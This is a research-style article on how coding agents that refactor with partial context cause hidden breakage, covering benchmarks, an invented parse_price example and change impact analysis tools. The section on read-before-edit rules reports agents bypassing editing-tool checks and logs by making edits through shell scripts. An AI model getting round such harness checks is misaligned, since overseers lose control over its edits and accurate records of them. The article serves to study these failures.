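# Evaluating hidden breakage when agents refactor code they see only in part

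## What is hidden breakage in a refactoring?

Refactoring is restructuring a program's code without changing its observable behaviour. Programmers refactor when they rename functions, split long files or move shared logic into one place. Coding agents now do this too. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that searches, reads, edits and runs code over many steps. It works in a repository, which contains a software project's files and the history of their changes.

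A large repository holds far more code than an agent reads in one job, so the agent often edits with partial context, meaning it has read only some of the code that its edit can affect. Code it never opened may rely on the behaviour it changed. Most projects guard against this with a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with expected ones. A regression test is a test that passed before an edit and should still pass after it. A failing regression test can expose broken code that the agent never read. If that code breaks but every test passes, the project has hidden breakage, which is a change to behaviour someone depends on that no check run before acceptance reveals.

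### Which behaviour has to stay the same

Refactoring is usually defined as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior", a definition that *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) repeats from an earlier book. It is hard to decide which behaviour counts as observable. William Opdyke, whose doctoral thesis introduced the term refactoring, required that the same inputs give the same outputs before and after the change. Mens and Tourwé (2004), in *A Survey of Software Refactoring*, point out that this is too weak for much software, since execution time is part of the behaviour of a real-time system, and memory use and power consumption are part of the behaviour of an embedded device.

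Opdyke listed seven preconditions to check before a refactoring, to ensure that the program's outputs stay the same. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) gives them all: a unique superclass, distinct class names, distinct member names, no redefinition of inherited variables, compatible signatures where a subclass redefines a function, type-safe assignments, and semantically equivalent references and operations. Nearly all of these concern names, declarations and types, which a tool can check by reading the code. The last is different because it comes close to restating the requirement that outputs stay the same.

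Let P be the old program, P′ the new one, and O a set of observations. Each observation o specifies a way of using the program and a result to record, such as a return value, a printed line, a file or an error. P′ preserves the behaviour of P relative to O if o(P) = o(P′) for every o in O. An edit that preserves behaviour relative to one set of observations can break it relative to a larger set. Hidden breakage is a difference between P and P′ on an observation that somebody depends on but that the checks before acceptance did not include.

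In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) explicitly choose which behaviour a refactoring must preserve. They study bugs in the automatic refactoring commands of Java editors. They count behaviour as preserved if the same outside code, run unchanged against the versions before and after the refactoring, gets the same return values, printed output, exceptions and visible state. They don't include running time. Whether it should be included depends on the project, and developers disagree about which behaviour counts.

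### Loud failures and hidden ones

A failure is loud when the build breaks or a test fails. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 refactoring bugs from IntelliJ IDEA, Eclipse and NetBeans. In 185 of them, the refactored program no longer compiled, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently from the original.

In one Eclipse bug the researchers describe, a method m in class B calls super.k(), meaning the version of k that belongs to B's parent class. Eclipse's "Push Down Method" command moves m into C, a subclass of B, where super.k() refers to a different k, and a program that used to print 10 prints 20. For each of the 41 behaviour changes, the researchers supply a short test, 15 lines on average, that passes on the original program and fails on the refactored one. These bugs were therefore easy to expose for anyone who already knew where to look. The ratio of 185 visible failures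 to 41 hidden ones does not measure how often each kind occurs, because the cases come from bug reports, and users presumably notice a compile error far more reliably than a wrong number.

Whether a break is hidden depends on the checks as much as on the edit. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat-bot plugin that upgraded lodash, a JavaScript library. In the old version, calling the sample function with a count of 3 returned three random elements. The new version ignores the count and returns one. The plugin's call still ran, because JavaScript does not check the number of arguments, but the plugin then stored an empty list of candidate venues. Six tests failed, and without them the same break would have been hidden.

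A failure can also be hidden at first and become obvious later. In a case from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), an agent's change to the parse_crontab project passed the tests for its own task and the next one. Later commits (recorded changes) added code that relied on a module-wide alias that the agent's version had left undefined, and 8 of 10 tests failed in code unrelated to the task. Strictly, the agent had left a requirement unmet rather than broken an old behaviour, but a broken behaviour can surface late in the same way.

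Agents seldom catch such breakage unaided. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on real Python projects and ran hidden tests after each request, without telling the agents the results. Depending on the model, in 23 to 43% of attempts the agent's work on a later request broke a test that had passed, usually one covering its own earlier work. The agents eventually got only 14 to 33% of the failed tests to pass. They relied on tests they had written themselves when submitting work, but this barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Every request asked for new behaviour, so the percentages do not carry over to refactoring.

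### An invented example: parse_price

In an invented example, a shop program has a function, parse_price, that converts the text of a price into a whole number of cents. Given "40.00", it returns 4000. A developer asks a coding agent to make the function return decimal currency units instead, such as 40.00, without changing anything the shop program does.

This can still count as a refactoring even though the function now returns something else. Fowler (2007), in *Is Changing Interfaces Refactoring*, accepts such changes if whoever changes the interface also changes all the callers. The observations that matter here are therefore the totals, invoices and files that the shop produces, not the return value of parse_price. The shop's suite has no test that calls parse_price directly and expects 4000, but such a test would fail even after a perfect refactoring, a nuisance that Mens and Tourwé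 also mention.

The function has twelve dependent sites, that is, places in code, configuration or data that rely on the behaviour under edit:

- Nine are direct calls, in the cart, the checkout and similar code.
- One is a call through a subclass. The code that works out the reorder budget uses a special class for supplier price lists, which inherits parse_price from the shop's general price reader.
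- One is the invoice export, which takes the name of the function from a configuration file and looks it up while the program runs.
- One is a separate accounting program in another repository. It reads the JSON file (a common text format for exchanging data) that the shop writes every night, and it expects cents.

The agent searches for direct calls and gets nine results. It opens seven of those sites and updates all nine, editing the other two from the lines in the search results alone. Its read coverage, the share of true dependent sites it opened before it finished editing, is 7/12, or 58%. It then runs the tests, which execute ten of the twelve sites. The tests check an amount, such as the cart total, at the nine direct calls, but at the subclass call they check only that the import finishes without an error. They never run the invoice export, and they cannot run the accounting program.

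| Dependent site | Number | Opened | Updated | Run by tests | Value checked | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Correct |
| Call through a subclass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Broken |
| Invoice export | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| Separate accounting program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 3 broken |

All tests pass, but the reorder budget is now a hundredth of what it should be. The invoice export still divides by 100, as if prices were in cents, so an item priced at 40.00 appears on the invoice at 0.40. The accounting program also reads 40.00 as 40 cents and books that amount.

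The agent never opened two of the nine correct sites, so an unread site is not necessarily broken. The three broken sites differ in what the agent would have had to do to get them right. A broader search of the repository could have led it to the subclass call. An ordinary search for callers can miss the invoice export because the method's name sits in a string, a problem Fowler warns about. The accounting program is outside the agent's reach. Fowler (2003) uses the term "published interface" for an interface with users outside the code base that defines it. To get this site right, the agent would have had to leave the accounting program unchanged and convert the price back to cents where the shop writes its JSON.

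### Why size and partial context each raise the risk

Suppose an agent reads every dependent site but still gets each one wrong with a small probability p. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one among n sites is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, that is about 6% for three sites, 22% for twelve and 64% for fifty. If tests catch a mistake at any given site with probability d, the p in the formula becomes p(1 − d). With d at 75%, the chance of at least one uncaught mistake falls to about 6% for twelve sites and 22% for fifty. Risk therefore grows with the number of dependent sites, even when the agent reads them all and tests catch most mistakes. In practice, mistakes may not be independent, because one careless search can miss a whole group of related call sites. For the same p, this makes edits with mistakes rarer than the formula suggests, but each such edit tends to contain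 more of them.

Some evidence suggests that agents edit too few files when a refactoring is large. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactoring tasks built from real commits, which change 11.5 source files on average. One task, in NASA's F'Prime flight software, touches 244 files, including tests. The best of six models, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks. Two other models, which Shi and colleagues examined more closely, edited about as many files as the developers had on changes of up to about five files, but too few on larger changes. They often found the core files but missed outlying call sites and configuration. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in library upgrades, where agents often updated some affected files and missed others. In both studies tests exposed the failures, so the breakage was not hidden, and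 all these models have newer successors. Still, the same pattern of omissions causes the damage in the shop example.

Partial context raises p while leaving n unchanged. The assumption that breaks, that a number is in cents, is in the code at the dependent site, so an agent that has not opened the site has to guess it. If c is read coverage and p differs between sites the agent has read and sites it has not, the expected number of broken sites is n × [c × p(read) + (1 − c) × p(unread)]. With twelve sites and made-up values of 2% for p(read) and 20% for p(unread), the agent breaks 0.24 sites on average if it reads all twelve and 1.14 if it reads only seven.

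Partial context probably lowers d as well. Code that an agent has trouble finding, because its link to the function runs through a configuration file or another program, is often missed by the test suite too. If the agent writes extra tests, it will write them for the sites it knows about. This argument is based on how such code works, and the size of the effect still needs to be measured. The effect is hard to see in ordinary data because big edits and partial reading tend to occur together.

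### What a bug-fix score leaves out

Many of the best-known scores for coding agents come from benchmarks in the format that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Each task comes from a pull request, or proposed change, that the maintainers of one of 12 popular Python projects had accepted. The pull request had to resolve an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and change the tests. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The developers' own change, called the gold patch, serves as the reference solution. Scoring uses two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must start passing, which shows that the problem has gone. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The tests are held back from the agent, as OpenAI's *Introducing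 SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains in presenting a human-checked subset of 500 tasks.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor in the same format, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This is real progress at resolving issues but weak evidence about large refactorings. In the original benchmark, the gold patch changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average, in code bases that average 438,000 lines. Shi and colleagues count 86% of the tasks in the Verified subset as changes to a single file. A one-file fix can alter a function that hundreds of others call, but in these tasks the developers mostly did not have to update callers in other files, the work at which the shop's agent failed.

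The score tells us even less about partial context. It doesn't reflect which files the agent opened, so an agent that read widely gets the same mark as one that guessed well. The tests come only from test files that the developers edited in their own change. If someone built a task of this kind from the shop, and the developers had edited only the checkout tests, even a good test of the reorder budget in another file would not affect the score. When the tests do catch a regression, the total doesn't distinguish it from other failures. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a patch that breaks something else and a missing patch all count as unsuccessful.

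Refactoring also lacks a natural fail-to-pass test, because it is not supposed to change behaviour. An agent that edits nothing passes every regression test. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore compiles the program, runs its tests, and then uses a tool called RefactoringMiner to confirm from the code's structure that the requested refactoring took place. A Codex agent running GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 39.4% of the tasks that combine several refactorings.

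## How much of the code do agents read before they edit it?

Coding agents log their searches, file reads and edits. Researchers can use these logs to reconstruct what an agent had seen when it changed the code. Most of this research is about bug fixes and starts from the developers' own patch, so the figures apply only partly to refactoring.

### How an agent ends up with a partial view

An agent often starts with a text search, typically using grep, a command that prints every line containing a given string, so what it finds depends on the string it picks. *ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents find the code they need, includes a case in which Django, a Python web framework, ignored a time zone setting when a project used several databases. The OpenHands agent searched for a function that only the MySQL code uses, so the results pointed to MySQL. It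 had listed the directories that hold the parallel SQLite and Oracle code but did not look inside them. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but fixed only the MySQL code.

An agent may read only part of a file it opens. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models. On a plain command line, one command that prints a chosen range of lines made up 6.9% of file reads by Claude Opus 4.6, 57.7% by Opus 5 and 76.4% by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference may reflect which command each model uses rather than how often it reads part of a file, since other commands can also print part of a file. Tools also cut files short. The agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) receives only the first and last 10,000 characters when it reads more than 30,000. An agent can therefore open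 a long file and still not see a call in the middle of it.

Code that an agent has read can later drop out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of coping with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In their fullest setup, the harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) replaces bulky old tool output with short placeholders once the history passes a first threshold. Past a second threshold, the model writes a summary that replaces the oldest events. The agent can retrieve the stored originals, but the models rarely did, and the option did not raise their scores. Many current models have larger windows, so a small job may never reach these thresholds, though a large refactoring is more likely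 to.

Summaries of code can lose a great deal. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 45 questions about the behaviour of 15 classes. It answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a summary of under 200 tokens, whether a leading model or a very small one had written the summary. An agent that summarises its own work may do better because it could keep the facts it expects to need, but it would still have to guess which facts those are.

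### What ContextBench found

Li and colleagues pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, removed duplicates and easier tasks, and kept 1,136 from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, experienced developers marked a gold context, the code needed to write the fix. They started from the gold patch and traced the functions and classes it uses, the inheritance between classes, and the flow of data and control.

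GPT-5 then had five attempts at the task with only this context. If any attempt passed the official tests, the context counted as sufficient, and a second annotator helped cut the redundant parts. If all five failed, two more annotators tried in turn, and the three agreed on a final version. The final contexts average about four files and 460 lines per task.

Let G be the gold context and A the context that the agent, just before it submits, declares it used for its patch. The measures are:

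- Recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the needed code that the agent has in its context.
- Precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|, the share of the agent's context that is needed.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are.

If G has 400 lines and A has 600, of which 300 are in G, recall is 75%, precision 50% and F1 60%. Li and colleagues compute all three for files, for blocks such as functions and classes, and for lines. These are their main results on a subset of 500 tasks:

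| Agent | Model | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 31% | 47% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 34% | 53% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 31% | 36% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 33% | 40% |
| Agentless | GPT-5 | 61% | 46% | 32% | 38% | 45% |
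| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 73% | 48% | 23% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 73% | 47% | 20% | 13% | 49% |
| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 72% | 58% | 20% | 23% | 51% |

No combination covered three quarters of the needed files. Elaborate search tools helped little. With GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent had the highest line recall, although it has only simple shell commands. The two models with the highest line recall also solved the most tasks, but four models are too few to draw a firm conclusion. All four date from 2025 and have newer successors, so these recall levels are probably out of date.

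Recall here is measured on A, the agent's own final list, so it can be low even when the agent saw the code. Li and colleagues also logged everything the agents opened. GPT-5 left 18% of the gold code it had seen out of its final list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 each left out about 43%. An agent may have used code it didn't list, but if these figures are roughly right, an agent can open a dependent site and still fail to take it into account.

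Li and colleagues removed tasks they considered semantically trivial, such as renaming a variable across many files. This is a problem for refactoring, because the main danger in such a rename is missing one of the places to change.

### Why finding the right file is not enough

File recall makes agents look better informed than they are. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) contains 345 cases from real projects in which a developer's next step required particular files. The median length of these files was 515 lines. In the 287 cases where the relevant lines were also marked, the median was 27 lines, or 4.7% of the file. An agent could read 100 lines of such a file, miss everything relevant and still get credit for finding the file. The search model that was best at placing the right files in its top 20 ranked fourth when scored on the marked lines.

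Agents also often missed the relevant files. In those 287 cases, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex never touched a relevant file 27% and 29% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini in a different setup missed 35% of the time. Some of these misses may not be real failures, because the labels do not cover every file that could have helped.

In one type of case, which is close to refactoring, the task is to find which other files are affected by an edit to one file. Qin and Xie tested only search methods, not agents, on these 58 cases. The best method placed 71% of the affected files among its first twenty suggestions. Even here, a file counts as affected only if the developers changed it too, not if someone only had to check it.

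### Read coverage and recall against a gold patch

Read coverage does include such files, because it divides by all the true dependent sites, whether or not they need an edit. In the shop example it was 7/12, or 58%. Given what Qin and Xie found, a site should count as opened only if the agent displayed the relevant lines with enough surrounding code to understand them. The two calls that the shop's agent edited straight from its search results therefore do not count as opened.

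Recall against a gold patch uses the code that the developers changed as its denominator. In the shop example, this code is similar to the twelve sites counted by read coverage, since a correct patch would edit eleven of them and leave only the accounting program unchanged. But if the developer had asked the agent to tidy up the inside of parse_price and keep returning cents, the gold patch would change only that function. An agent that read and edited only parse_price would then have a recall of 100% and a read coverage of 0/12. If its version returned zero for an empty price where the old one raised an error, some of the twelve unread sites might break.

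The diagnosis of why an agent failed can change with the functions chosen as the reference for what it should have read. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 runs with the functions that the gold patch changed, on average 2.1 functions in 1.4 files. With two of the three agents they tested, 60 to 69% of the stronger models' failed runs edited at least half of the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that finding the code is not the main problem. When they added functions one call away to the reference, they classed more of the failures as runs that had not opened enough of the relevant files. They prefer the narrow reference because low precision then clearly means unneeded exploration. That is reasonable for a bug fix, where most neighbouring functions can be left alone, but a refactoring is most likely to cause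 hidden breakage in those neighbours.

ContextBench falls somewhere in between. Its gold contexts include code that nobody edited, but GPT-5 only had to pass the official tests with them. If no test runs the invoice export, a context that omits it can still pass. An agent can therefore have high recall on ContextBench but low read coverage. To measure read coverage, someone first has to establish the true dependent sites, which is much harder than listing the files in a patch.

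### Evidence that surrounding code adds nothing

All this assumes that it helps to see more than the code being edited. Sam-Bodden's main experiment suggests otherwise. It covers all 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose gold patch changes at least two files, minus one whose gold patch failed its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task with three different views of the files that needed changing:

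| What the model saw | Mean length in tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
| The code to be edited, plus class outlines and function signatures for the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |
| The code to be edited, without the rest | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |

Sam-Bodden preregistered the prediction that the outlines and signatures (function names and parameters) would help. The model solved four tasks only with them and six only without them (p = 0.75). From these counts, a rough 95% interval for their effect runs from 12 percentage points worse to 6 better, so a small benefit is still possible. With a short sketch of the calls among the edited functions, the model solved 26 tasks, against 23 in a fresh run without it, a difference that is also within the noise. The fresh run used the same settings as the one that solved 25, and six tasks changed their result between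 the two.

I would not stretch this to hidden breakage.

The model had one attempt at each edit and could not search, open more files or run tests. Sam-Bodden notes that differences between the views are hardest to detect under these conditions. More importantly, every view contained all the code that the gold patch changes. In the shop example, the agent would be given the subclass call, the invoice export and the code that writes the JSON file, all of which its search missed. The views differed only in how they showed the rest of the same files. None added unedited callers from other files, and a signature would seldom show that a caller expects cents.

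Another limitation is that the scoring relied on the benchmark's own tests, so the three views could have led to quite different amounts of hidden breakage without affecting the score.

The experiment gives a good reason not to assume that reading more code is better. Whole files took 3.7 times as many tokens as the edited code alone and solved no more tasks. The right context is not always enough either. In *RefactorPlatform* (2026), 5% of refactoring tasks failed in every configuration, regardless of the retrieval method. Testing whether unread sites cause breakage would require an experiment that varies which dependent sites the agent sees while keeping the task the same.

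### Do agents edit files they have not opened?

The most direct figures from 2026 come from one team's Claude Code logs. In April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6 of 234,760 tool calls in her team's logs. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the agent read 6.6 files for every file it edited between January 30 and February 12. The ratio fell to 2.8 over the next three weeks and to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. In that last period, one edit in three went to a file that the agent had not read recently. It may have read some of those files earlier in the session, so at most a third of its edits went to files it had never opened.

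The cause is uncertain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. The first, on March 4, lowered the default effort setting, which governs how long the model reasons, and was later reversed. Most of the fall had happened by March 4 or within days of it. The other two changes came after March 23, too late to explain these ratios. VibeCodeHQ also mentions a change on February 9 that let the model decide how long to reason. Its timing fits better, but the team was also running more agents at once by then, so the work itself may have changed.

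Better evidence that effort affects reading comes from Badertdinov and Golubev, who ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks at several effort settings. The average number of actions rose from 31 at the lowest setting to 54 at the highest, and more than half of the extra actions were for exploring and reading. Their figures imply about 1.2 file reads per edit at the lowest setting and 1.6 at the highest. These ratios count actions rather than distinct files, so they are not comparable with Laurenzo's.

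Some harnesses require agents to read a file before editing it. Fan and colleagues' harness blocks its editing tools from changing an existing file until the agent has read that file in the current session. The instructions in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) go further and require the agent to read the relevant section rather than rely on a search result. In the shop, such a rule would make the agent open the two call sites it edited from search results, raising its read coverage from 7/12 to 9/12, or 75%. The three broken sites would stay unread because the agent never tries to edit them.

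Agents can also get around these checks. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its edits through short Python scripts on a plain command line, which bypass any check built into an editing tool. *Before the First Edit* (2026) raises the same problem for logs, since an agent can change source files through the shell without triggering the recorded editing step. Logs can miss reads in the same way. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes another coding assistant that, in 92% of 91 real tasks, did not use the official reading tool on a file its instructions told it to read first. In some of those tasks, though, it had printed the file with a shell command. A measurement of read coverage therefore has to include code the agent displayed through the shell, or it will wrongly count that code as unread.

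## Can change impact analysis tell which code an edit will affect?

Change impact analysis is a family of methods for identifying which parts of a program an edit may affect. Developers can run it before an edit to estimate how much work it will take, or afterwards to decide what to retest. It produces an impact set, which lists the dependent sites it finds to be possibly affected. Anyone measuring hidden breakage needs such a list to work out how much of the relevant code an agent read and to decide which behaviour to check.

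### Graphs, slices and atomic changes

The simplest methods use a dependency graph. Each function, class or file is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A relies on B. In a call graph, the arrows are function calls. To find what an edit to B may affect, a tool starts at B and follows the arrows backwards, first to the functions that call B, then to their callers. Following the chain to its end catches distant effects but can flag much of the program. Stopping after one step keeps the list of affected functions short but misses any function that gets the changed value through another function.

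In *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016) planted 17,000 small faults in ten Java projects and compared the predictions of four types of call graph with how the errors actually spread. The more sophisticated graphs missed less of the affected code, but the most basic one gave the best balance between missed code and false alarms, which surprised the researchers.

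Program slicing is finer-grained because it follows values and decisions as well as calls. A forward slice from a statement contains every statement whose result or execution may depend on it. Suppose the shop's checkout stores the result of parse_price, adds it to a total, and waives the delivery charge if the total exceeds 5000. The forward slice from the call includes the addition, the delivery charge and the comparison with 5000, which goes wrong if prices are no longer in cents. It leaves out a nearby line that prints the product's name. This detail makes the analysis harder, since the tool has to work out which variables can refer to the same data.

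Both methods require knowing where the edit is. In 2001, Barbara Ryder and Frank Tip proposed breaking the difference between two versions of an object-oriented program into atomic changes, such as adding an empty method, changing a method's body or deleting a field. One type of atomic change is a change in method lookup, which determines which method a call runs. If someone adds parse_price to the shop's supplier subclass, existing calls on supplier price lists will run the new method, even though nobody edited those calls.

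Chianti, a tool for Java, put this idea into practice. It works in three steps:

1. It compares the two versions and lists the atomic changes, along with any that depend on each other. A new call to a new method, for example, cannot compile without that method.
2. It takes the call graph of each test on the old version. A test counts as affected if its graph contains a changed or deleted method, or a call whose lookup has changed.
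3. For each affected test, it uses the call graph on the new version to list the atomic changes that could have altered the result.

Over a year of changes to Daikon, a program analysis tool, Chianti marked an average of 52% of the unit tests as affected (cited in Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026, *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*). On average, only about 4% of the atomic changes could have influenced any one affected test. The second figure is arguably more useful, because it means a developer with a failing test can use Chianti to narrow a long edit down to the small part to examine.

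For the shop, an analysis like Chianti's would list the supplier import test as affected, even though it still passes. It would list nothing for the invoice export, because no test runs it.

### What recorded runs add

Dynamic impact analysis uses records of what the program did when it ran. One common rule puts a function in the impact set if it ran after the changed function in at least one recorded run, since only then could the change have influenced it. This excludes calls that the source code allows but that never happen. It also finds links that don't appear in the source code, if a recorded run used them.

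*From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes such methods as more precise than static ones, which only read the code, but slow to run and prone to miss affected code because they depend on the test suite. This dependence is a serious problem for detecting hidden breakage. If the recordings come from the shop's tests, they cover the same ten sites that the tests run and again miss the invoice export. A recording of the real shop on a day when it exported invoices would include the export, but not the accounting program, which runs separately and reads the file later.

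### Scoring the shop's impact set

The precision of an impact set is the share of flagged sites that depend on the edited behaviour, and its recall is the share of dependent sites that the analysis flagged.

Suppose a static call graph flags 25 sites in the shop, including the nine direct calls and the subclass call. The other 15 are false alarms. Some call an unrelated function also named parse_price, and others use the price reader only to look up a currency. The graph misses the invoice export and the accounting program.

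- Recall = 10/12 = 83%
- Precision = 10/25 = 40%
- F1 = 54%

An agent that opened all 25 sites would raise its read coverage from 58% to 83%, but would make 15 unnecessary reads. That seems worthwhile, particularly because one of the new sites is the subclass call that the agent broke.

The scores are much worse if the impact set is treated as a list of broken code. Only three of the twelve dependent sites broke, and the graph flags one of them, so its precision for breakage would be 1/25, or 4%, and its recall 1/3. A site can depend on changed behaviour and still be correct, either because the agent updated it or because it never uses the part that changed.

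### Links that a static graph misses

The shop's invoice export uses reflection, which looks up a function by name while the program runs, so the source code contains no call for the graph to record. Java programs can also load whole classes this way. Ryder (2006) outlines an algorithm that updates the analysis whenever a running program loads a new class. But a developer who wants the impact set before running the program still has to guess which names it might look up.

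Configuration complicates impact analysis even without reflection, because changing a timeout, a currency or a feature switch can change what code does without any edit to the code. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) describes a way to trace effects between requirements, configuration values and functions by combining similarity of wording with a dependency graph, though this is so far only a proposal. Changes to build files, which describe how to turn source code into a working program, also often cascade beyond the modified files, and reviewers have few tools for following the consequences, according to *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications* (2026).

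Programs can share a data format without calling each other. A tool could connect the shop to the accounting program if it had both repositories and could match the file and field names, but it would find only that both programs use a price field. The assumption that matters, that the price is in cents, may not be written down anywhere.

In dynamic languages such as Python and JavaScript, variables need not have declared types, so a tool that finds the call reader.parse_price(text) may be unable to tell which class's method will run. It can link the call to every method named parse_price, which adds false alarms, or only to those it can identify with confidence, which misses real dependents. Programs in these languages can also replace a method while they run. A static graph that does well on Java may therefore do worse on Python, which many coding benchmarks use.

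### Language models as a filter on the graph

Static graphs flag too much code and miss links that people can often infer, so several research groups have added language models. Yadavally and Nguyen's tool, RIPPLE, works in two phases, starting from a bug report and a seed, which is the first method to change.

In the first phase, RIPPLE collects every method changed in the last 100 commits that touched the seed's file, on the assumption that code that changed together before will do so again. It then adds the methods that these methods call and the other members of their classes. On average, this excludes 86% of the repository's methods while keeping 77% of those the developers changed. Precision at this point is only 6%.

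In the second phase, a language model writes a step-by-step plan for the change from the bug report and the seed's code. RIPPLE splits the candidates into groups connected by dependencies, and a model picks the affected methods in each group from the plan and short descriptions of the methods. The model repeats this selection several times, and RIPPLE keeps only the methods that appear in every answer. Keeping methods that appear in at least one answer raises recall from 36% to 51% but lowers precision from 28% to 18%. This second setting is probably better for finding hidden breakage, since missing an affected site may lead to a wrong invoice, while an extra site only adds some reading.

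Stengg and colleagues' tool, katIA, uses a simpler graph and gives the model more freedom. For each changed method, it lists the direct callers and callees. For a field, it lists the methods that read or write it, and for a class, the classes that use, extend or implement it and those that it uses, extends or implements. A model receives this list with the bug report and the seed changes, and may remove or add entries. One version uses a single prompt, while the other uses three agents in sequence, one to gather evidence for each entry, one to revise the list and one to format the answer.

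The table shows the main results, with methods matched by class and method name. The dependency, history and Athena rows all use RIPPLE's test set. Athena is an earlier tool that combines dependencies with code similarity.

| Method | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit history alone | 100 commits | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Dependencies alone | 100 commits | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
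| Athena | 100 commits | 18.0% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o | 100 commits | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| katIA's static list alone | 263 commits | 16.9% | 24.9% | 15.6% |
| katIA, one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 263 commits | 39.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| katIA, three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 263 commits | 37.8% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

Each score is an average over commits, so F1 cannot be calculated exactly from the other two columns. The two test sets differ, so comparisons between RIPPLE and katIA are approximate.

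On both test sets, the model helps most clearly by removing false alarms. RIPPLE's precision is more than three times that of dependencies alone, and both katIA versions in the table have more than twice the precision of katIA's static list. The effect on recall depends on the design. RIPPLE loses almost half of what dependencies alone would find, while the three-agent katIA finds more than its static list does. The extra agents raise the median cost per commit from 0.05 to 0.6 US cents and the time from 0.6 to 11 seconds, which is trivial compared with the cost and time of a large refactoring. Stengg and colleagues note that they cannot yet tell whether the gain comes from having three agents or from extra model calls and a more structured prompt.

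The model does seem to need the graph. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) used simple prompts to have GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini predict the affected code. The median F1 was 0%, so in at least half of the cases the models did not correctly identify any affected item. All these models have much stronger successors, and the model in katIA could not look at the repository. A current agent with search tools might do considerably better.

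In the table, dependency analysis alone finds 65% of the affected methods on RIPPLE's test set but only 25% on katIA's, probably in part because the teams chose the seed differently. Yadavally and Nguyen used the method with the most dependency links to the others that changed in the same commit, which favours dependency analysis. Stengg and colleagues had people read each bug report and decide which changes fixed the bug and which merely followed from the fix. Their test set also includes newly created code, which a graph of the old version cannot contain. The lower figure is probably closer to what a developer would get for a bug fix.

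Both test sets count code as affected if developers changed it in the same bug fix, so neither measures dependent sites in the sense used here. In one of Yadavally and Nguyen's examples, developers removed the same redundant clean-up code from two parser classes. The two edits served one purpose, but neither made the other necessary. Code that depends on the edited method but needs no edit is not counted. Recall against a gold patch has the same gap. So katIA would not necessarily find 38% of the code that an agent's edit could break. The share could be higher for the callers of one function. It could be lower for links through files, since katIA's static step ignores reflection, indirect dependencies and outside libraries, and the test set leaves out configuration files.

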